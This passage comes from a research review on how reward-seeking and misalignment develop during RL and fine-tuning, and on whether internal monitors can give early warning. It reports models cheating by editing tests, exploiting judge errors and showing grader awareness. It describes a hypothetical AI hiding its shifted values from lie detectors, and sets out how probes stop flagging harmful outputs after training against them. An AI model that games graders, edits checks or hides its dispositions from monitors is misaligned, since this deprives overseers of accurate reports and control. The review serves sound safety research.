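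This counts against the idea that RL on checkable tasks always makes models seek reward. It is weaker evidence that Olmo does not seek reward, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents and training right. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the set-up was poor. The two models may also differ because, for instance, Olmo's RL was too short or its tasks gave fewer clues about the grader. The o3 result comes from one run, so nobody knows how much the trend would vary if OpenAI trained the model again.

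Two other models show that the type of reward matters. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used RL to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to cheat this way. On short Python tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster.

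However, cheating and reward-seeking are different. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that went round in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat because it expects the grader to notice. That model behaves well but is still seeking reward, so counting instances of cheating during training would miss it.

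Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also provides some evidence from inside a frontier model. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, simple classifiers trained on Fable 5's activations showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unverbalised reasoning about graders. Steering the activations against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

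The steering result matters because it suggests that the model used its representation of the grader to earn reward, whereas a classifier can pick up information that a model never uses. "Grew over training" fits a series of small jumps as well as it fits a gradual increase. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed signs of awareness of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

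### How selection can build a trait gradually

None of these training runs directly rewarded caring about graders, but a trait can still spread if answers that show it tend to earn more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next.

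In the simplest version, each answer is a member of a population and its reward is its fitness, so an answer's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its reward. Suppose that 10% of answers show a trait, and that these earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. After one round, the share with the trait is

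0.1 × 0.8 / 0.53 ≈ 15%

After further rounds, the share of answers with the trait is 22%, 31%, 42% and 54%. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the log-odds rise by a constant 0.47. If the trait starts in one answer in a million, it takes about 25 rounds to reach 10% and then only about 9 more to reach 90%.

The general equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. In the example, ω is 0.8/0.53 ≈ 1.51 for answers with the trait and 0.5/0.53 ≈ 0.94 for the rest. The covariance, called the selection term, is therefore 0.051, the same rise of about five points. The last part, the transmission term, measures changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero when researchers measure the trait from the text, because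 the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It may not be zero when they measure the trait from the activations, because the model may represent the trait differently after training.

### How real updates differ from the simple example

Soubki and colleagues define ω as an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and they measure it by running the same answers through both versions of the model. In actual RL, this ratio is not the reward divided by the average reward. Many developers use GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each prompt and gives each one a score relative to the others, called the advantage.

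Adding 1 to every reward in the example would slow the trait's spread in the simple version, so that it reached about 12% after one round instead of 15%, but it would leave every advantage unchanged. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with each other, so a trait doesn't gain merely because it is common in answers to easy prompts.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how one update changes the probability of a particular answer. Leaving out a correction factor and the noise from sampling, it is

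change in π(i) = η × π(i) × Σ π(j) × K(i, j) × A(j)

where π(i) is the current probability of answer i, A(j) is the advantage of answer j, and η is the learning rate. K(i, j) measures how much training on answer j also affects answer i. Suppose that each kind of answer affects only itself, with K = 1, that η is 0.1, and that the advantage is the reward minus the average reward. The trait in the example then goes from 10% to about 10.03% in one update, instead of to 15%. In a neural network, training on one answer does affect others, so a trait can spread to prompts on which the model has never received a reward for it.

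Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and it earned reward only for correct answers. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers regularly measured how much a wrong hint swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 questions. In runs where at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. The sum of the estimated selection terms closely matched the measured change throughout training.

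This is a clear case of training that rewards correct answers but produces sycophancy. The term "hitchhiking" understates how much sycophancy itself can raise the score, because a weak model that follows a fairly reliable hint may well score higher than one that tries to do the sum. The runs were also tiny, with 100 updates and 12,800 answers each, while Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run with over 100 million attempts in four weeks.

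The Price equation gives the total change in a trait but does not show which part of the training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports tests of the framework across several RL pipelines. The framework is meant to help developers find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait, instead of training against the trait afterwards.

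### Is an abrupt internal change still possible?

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any update, however large. Its success is therefore not evidence that traits spread gradually. If a new circuit suddenly made a model much more likely to give sycophantic answers, the selection term for that update would be large.

Small updates make selection gradual. If no answer's probability changes by more than 10% in an update, the odds of a trait can grow by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9 per update, so its probability needs at least 22 updates to rise from 10% to 90%. But the probability of a long answer can change faster, because raising each token's probability by 0.1% makes a 1,000-token answer about 2.7 times as likely.

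Selection can also accelerate, because the factor K in the update equation depends on the network's current state. If the model forms a general concept of a grader, training on a coding task might then affect its behaviour in many other tasks that have graders. The internal change could be abrupt even if behaviour took hundreds of updates to change. Soubki and colleagues' test of internal traits could not have detected a change in how the model represents a trait, because they froze the layers where they measured the trait to keep the transmission term at zero.

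The best example of a sudden switch under RL comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which studies agents that must learn to change their approach after their own failures. If too few groups of attempts contained a success, RL only strengthened what the agent already tended to do. Above a threshold, the agent learned the new action, applied it across different rules and became decisive. The paper suggests that the change spreads to every obstacle and tool at once, and compares this with the formation of induction heads and with grokking. The regret-landscape theory also predicts sudden changes of policy in RL. Both results come from simple artificial worlds. The first paper's RL experiment could not yet be run on a real pre-trained model because Olmo-3-7B did not play whole games reliably.

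A sharp boundary can separate training set-ups even if dispositions change gradually within each run. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a mathematical toy model to study when RL selects for reasoning about reward. In the model, RL can select for this reasoning even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough. A boundary separates the combinations of initial rarity and task diversity that lead to this outcome from those that don't. Two runs on either side of it would end with very different dispositions, but the disposition could have grown or shrunk steadily in each run.

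Current evidence better supports gradual than sudden growth in reward-seeking. The gap in o3 seems to have risen over more than one interval, the internal distinction in Fable 5 reportedly grew over training, and selection could explain both simply. Behaviour, at least, can be measured much more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested models every 10 steps during 300-step RL runs to see when they began to exploit errors by the language model that judged their answers. If exploitation rose evenly, each of the 30 intervals would account for about 3% of the total rise. The study dates the onset of exploitation to the first of two consecutive tests in which the rate is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. A slow, steady rise would also cross that threshold at a particular step, so only the full curve can show whether the rise was sudden.

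## Could internal signals raise an alarm in time?

Internal signals could raise an alarm in time for some dispositions, if someone has already named the disposition and found how it shows up in the model's activations. The best-tested monitor of this kind detected nearly all the misaligned checkpoints in short fine-tuning runs, but usually no sooner than a behavioural test would have. Signals that respond to any sudden change require less prior knowledge, but they can miss a slow drift completely. Very little of the evidence comes from predictions that researchers made before they knew the outcome.

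### Change detectors and trait trackers

A change detector responds when some general property of the network or its training changes quickly, whatever the model is learning. The simplest is the slope of the loss curve, which Barez and colleagues call the crudest instrument because it misses most transitions. The gradient norm and the LLC are also change detectors when researchers use them to look for jumps or plateaus.

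A trait tracker measures a named trait against a fixed reference. The reference can be a persona direction or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise a behaviour from the model's activations.

| Signal | What developers need beforehand | Cost at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss, gradient norm | A threshold | Almost nothing, since training produces both anyway |
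| LLC | Tuned sampling settings and a threshold | Many sampling steps around the checkpoint |
| Probe | Labelled examples of the behaviour and a threshold | One pass over a set of texts |
| Persona direction | Prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, and a threshold | One pass over a set of prompts |
| Behavioural test, for comparison | Questions and a way to score the answers | Writing and scoring every answer |

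The LLC takes more compute to measure than the other internal signals. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls it "extremely non-trivial" to measure, even though the paper deals with lightweight models. Barez and colleagues say that the version for single attention heads also takes a lot of compute, and that researchers have so far used it only on toy models.

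Change detectors don't need a list of traits, but someone still has to work out what each alarm means. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracks an internal ratio in an image model after the researchers disturb its training. When the disturbance acted gradually, the ratio diverged from that of a healthy run about eight epochs before accuracy did. However, one disturbed run later outperformed the healthy one. An alarm based on the ratio would have correctly detected a change, but a developer could not have known from it whether to stop the run. In Rao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, spikes in the gradient norm did not even consistently match the changes in behaviour.

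### How a slow drift escapes notice

Suppose that a tracker takes one reading of a trait at each checkpoint, and that each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Call this one noise unit. The trait itself drifts upwards by 0.02 noise units per checkpoint. Since both readings contain errors, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Compare two readings taken d checkpoints apart:

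expected gap, in standard deviations = 0.02 × d / 1.41

The gap between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.014 standard errors, which is far too small to notice. After 200 checkpoints, the gap from the start is about 2.8 standard errors, and random error alone would produce a rise that large only about once in 430 comparisons.

Fitting a straight line to all the readings works better still. With n readings, the standard error of the slope is roughly √(12/n³), so the drift exceeds three standard errors after about 65 checkpoints, when the trait has moved only 1.3 noise units.

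So a detector that compares each checkpoint with the one before will miss gradual change, but a tracker that compares each checkpoint with the start may still catch it. Comparing the LLC with its starting value would not help much, because a model's complexity changes for many reasons over a long run, and a large total change would not point to any particular disposition.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses probes to flag cheating during RL, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless examples in a validation set. That error rate can be acceptable for judging single outputs, but a tracker with the same rate, used once at each of 200 checkpoints, would raise about ten false alarms in a harmless run. The developer would need to set a stricter threshold, or raise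 an alarm only when several readings in a row exceed the original one.

A tracker can also fail because the trait's direction moves. In OLMo, the earliest persona directions had a cosine of 0.3 with the final ones. If a fixed reference has that cosine with the current direction, a shift along the current direction registers at only 0.3 of its real size, and the gap of 2.8 shrinks to about 0.85. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from neighbouring checkpoints stayed similar throughout, and that most of the movement came early in pre-training. A reference taken at the start of fine-tuning should therefore stay accurate for longer than one taken early in pre-training.

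The internal coordinates of a model can move even more than this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary of features accounted for about 91% of the variation in the activations at its own checkpoint. On the other checkpoint, it did worse than guessing the average activation. Correcting for a rotation between the checkpoints raised the figure to 73%.

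A developer could refit the reference regularly, but it might then drift with the model. Keeping the original reference as well would at least show when the two differ.

### A monitor for seven traits

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built the most complete tracker so far for the onset of misalignment. They followed seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The method works as follows:

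1. Before fine-tuning, the model reads 30 questions after each of five system prompts that express a trait and five that contradict it. The difference between the average activations gives the direction for that trait.
2. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, the model reads 115 neutral prompts. The researchers average its activations and record how far the average has moved along each of the seven directions.
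3. A random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, converts these seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

To calibrate the third step, the researchers fine-tuned each model on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They used only these runs to choose the 6% threshold. They then tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. At 217 of the 468 checkpoints in the new runs, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

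The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms at five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Simpler signals did worse:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

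The choice of traits also mattered. The monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used random directions.

The monitor gave hardly any advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate of misalignment crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. The best results were on risky financial advice, where the average lead for Llama was 10 steps, or one checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly useful as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

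The random forest gives little notice partly because it learns to estimate the current rate of misalignment, so an accurate estimate should cross 6% exactly when behaviour does. Training it to predict the rate 20 steps later might give more notice, though probably with more errors. The point at which behaviour crosses 6% is also measured imprecisely. At each checkpoint the model answered 72 questions once each, so a true rate of 6% means about four misaligned answers, give or take two. A lead of one checkpoint in a single run could easily be noise.

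All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so one could reasonably count them as early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed safe had no false alarms, but all of them used the number sequences. Even if those runs were independent, zero false alarms in 12 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 22% per run.

In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned the models on one version or the other. In the safe runs, the activations moved 72% as far as in the dangerous runs for Llama and 65% as far for Qwen. The monitor still raised false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints, and it missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. A monitor that measured only how far the activations had moved would have had much more trouble telling the two kinds of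 run apart.

### When the training set-up changes

The monitor performs much worse outside the conditions in which the researchers calibrated it. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The activations finished moving within 10 steps instead of about 60, and the monitor consistently underestimated the rate of misalignment. It still ranked checkpoints well, so the signal was present but the threshold was wrong.

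Transfer to larger models was unpredictable. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 but all of them in the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. After recalibration on that Qwen model's own runs, it missed 16.4% of them.

Long runs cause a different problem because harmless changes also accumulate. During 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on movement along the main direction of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adjusting for the number of steps almost eliminated these false alarms and still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice. This qualifies the drift example above, because a developer with enough checkpoints can easily show that a reading has moved, but also has to know how far it would have moved in a harmless run of the same length.

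The monitor also needs examples of misalignment in its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it without any harmful advice, it still missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in advice runs. When they removed the extreme-sports data as well, it missed 68.0%. For three of the four models, the remaining calibration data contained hardly any dangerous checkpoints. A developer who has identified the right traits therefore still needs examples of how far those traits move when a model goes wrong.

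When fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned, the original monitor never raised an alarm at any threshold, and recalibration did not make it reliable. This is the most important failure for slow drift. A developer who takes a new reference at the start of each training stage could have the same problem if an earlier stage has already changed the model's dispositions. Nghiem and colleagues did not test RL, where reward-seeking appears to grow.

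### Evidence from finished runs and from forecasts

It is much easier to find a warning sign after a change has happened than to predict the change. Suppose a researcher knows when a change happened and searches 50 internal quantities for one that moved shortly before it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so by coincidence, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look like an early warning. The researcher can also choose the threshold that gives the longest warning time. *Feature Lottery?* acknowledges this problem in its own results, which come from one run per condition with thresholds chosen afterwards.

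Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and match changes in the LLC to known events only after training. According to the survey, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

This question was already open in 2023, when Mikhail Samin asked in the comments on *Towards Developmental Interpretability* whether researchers would be able to look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, a founder of the programme, replied that performance lags behind a transition and that the learning coefficient seemed to show the transition earlier in toy models. He did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

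Nghiem and colleagues' study falls between the two kinds of evidence. They fixed the monitor before testing it on new datasets, which rules out the worst forms of hindsight, but the monitor estimates how misaligned a model is now and does not predict how misaligned it will become.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast when induction heads would form in small transformers. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and set an alarm to go off when a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, passed a set strength. The models learned to copy repeated text a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the run up to that point. An alarm based on the loss was equally good at predicting which runs would learn to copy sooner, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight.

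Howe then published the rule and applied it unchanged to new runs. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetitive training text, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

Howe also found two problems with the alarm. He built a language in which knowing the previous token helps with prediction even when there is nothing to copy, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate also made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule that predicts the event at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This rule was right in all five runs of a further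 blind test.

In earlier grokking experiments, Howe also tried a general signal that required no knowledge of the task. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a test Howe had specified in advance. It had mostly been detecting Howe's own intervention in training.

Howe's results show that researchers can forecast a transition when they know what comes before it. The survey's statement about the LLC still holds, because Howe used a specific circuit. Dispositions are harder to forecast, since nobody knows of a part of the model that always forms before honesty or reward-seeking does. Howe makes a similar point about most capabilities of concern, and adds that frontier developers have only one run of each model and no comparison runs in which the capability could not form.

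### Is gradual change safer?

One commenter on the 2023 agenda, johnswentworth, thought its founders had understated the case for studying phase transitions. Developers most need to detect sudden changes, because slow ones give anyone watching plenty of time to respond.

Internal signals could raise an alarm in time if developers measure the right ones. Suppose that the rate of a harmful behaviour is 0.1% and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per checkpoint. The rate reaches 1% after about 46 checkpoints and 10% after about 94. A developer who knew the slope could predict the problem long before it became common. But rare behaviour is hard to measure by sampling, so the developer would need very large tests or a good internal signal to find the slope.

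The opposing worry is that no single step prompts anyone to act. If a company compares each model only with its predecessor and accepts an increase of up to one percentage point, 20 updates could add 20 points without breaking the rule. In the forum post *Will AI systems drift into misalignment* (2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe a fictional AI system whose values shift. The early shifts are obvious and the developers correct them, but as the system becomes more strategic, it starts to hide its new values. Lie detectors still detect this, so the developers adjust the training until the detectors stop firing.

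The story is hypothetical, but an experiment supports its last step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model against a fixed probe for harmful outputs. The activations for harmful and harmless outputs moved together until both lay on the side the probe treats as harmless. The probe stopped flagging harmful outputs, although a newly trained probe could still have distinguished the two groups. A developer who saw only the original probe's scores would have thought the problem was solved.

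The first argument concerns how much time a developer has to respond, and the second concerns whether the developer uses it. Gradual change is safer than a jump when the developer measures the disposition against a fixed starting point, sets a limit beforehand, and does not train the model to satisfy the monitor. Without these precautions, gradual change could be more dangerous, because a jump gives people a reason to investigate. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 probably left time to respond, but the method that revealed it required fine-tuning dozens of copies of each checkpoint.

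### A test with the rules fixed in advance

A prospective test for dispositions could use much of Howe's procedure. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a monitor can predict when a model will become reward-seeking during RL. They would need to do the following:

1. Define the event by an absolute standard, such as the log-odds of a particular behaviour exceeding a fixed level in two consecutive tests. Howe first tried half of each run's own maximum, but a single outlier could distort that definition.
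2. Choose the signals. These should include a trait tracker with directions taken from the starting checkpoint, a change detector such as the LLC, the training loss, and a behavioural test that costs about as much as the tracker.
3. Set every threshold using earlier runs, including some in which the disposition cannot develop. Some of these should be traps. For example, a model could learn a great deal about graders in a setting where acting on that knowledge earns nothing.
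4. Vary the speed of the change by giving the model the relevant training examples undiluted in some runs and spread among a hundred times as many harmless examples in others.
5. Publish the signals, thresholds and expected lead times, then train new models and score the predictions once.

The fourth step would test directly whether change detectors miss gradual formation. If the trait tracker worked at both speeds and the LLC only at the faster one, the drift example would have some experimental support. The researchers would need to test behaviour in situations that resemble the training examples, because dilution can confine a disposition to those situations.

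A study of such alarms should report missed events, false alarms per run and how much warning the alarm gave. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% per run, it would need 59 harmless runs without a false alarm. That many runs would be affordable for small models but not for frontier ones. The study should give the warning time in hours as well as training steps, because ten steps are of little use if people need a day to investigate.

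A frontier developer with only one training run could still write down the alarm thresholds before the run starts. If an alarm went off, the developer could continue training two copies from the same checkpoint, one as planned and one with different data. The first copy would show whether the alarm was right, and the second would show whether the intervention worked. Barez and colleagues describe a similar cycle in four steps: monitor a quantity, define its acceptable range in advance, intervene if it leaves that range, and test the model again. They know of no published system that carries out the whole cycle at scale.

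This design still tests only for dispositions that the researchers thought of. To find out how well a monitor works on others, a second team could choose the disposition and the training data, and reveal both to the monitoring team only after it had submitted its predictions.
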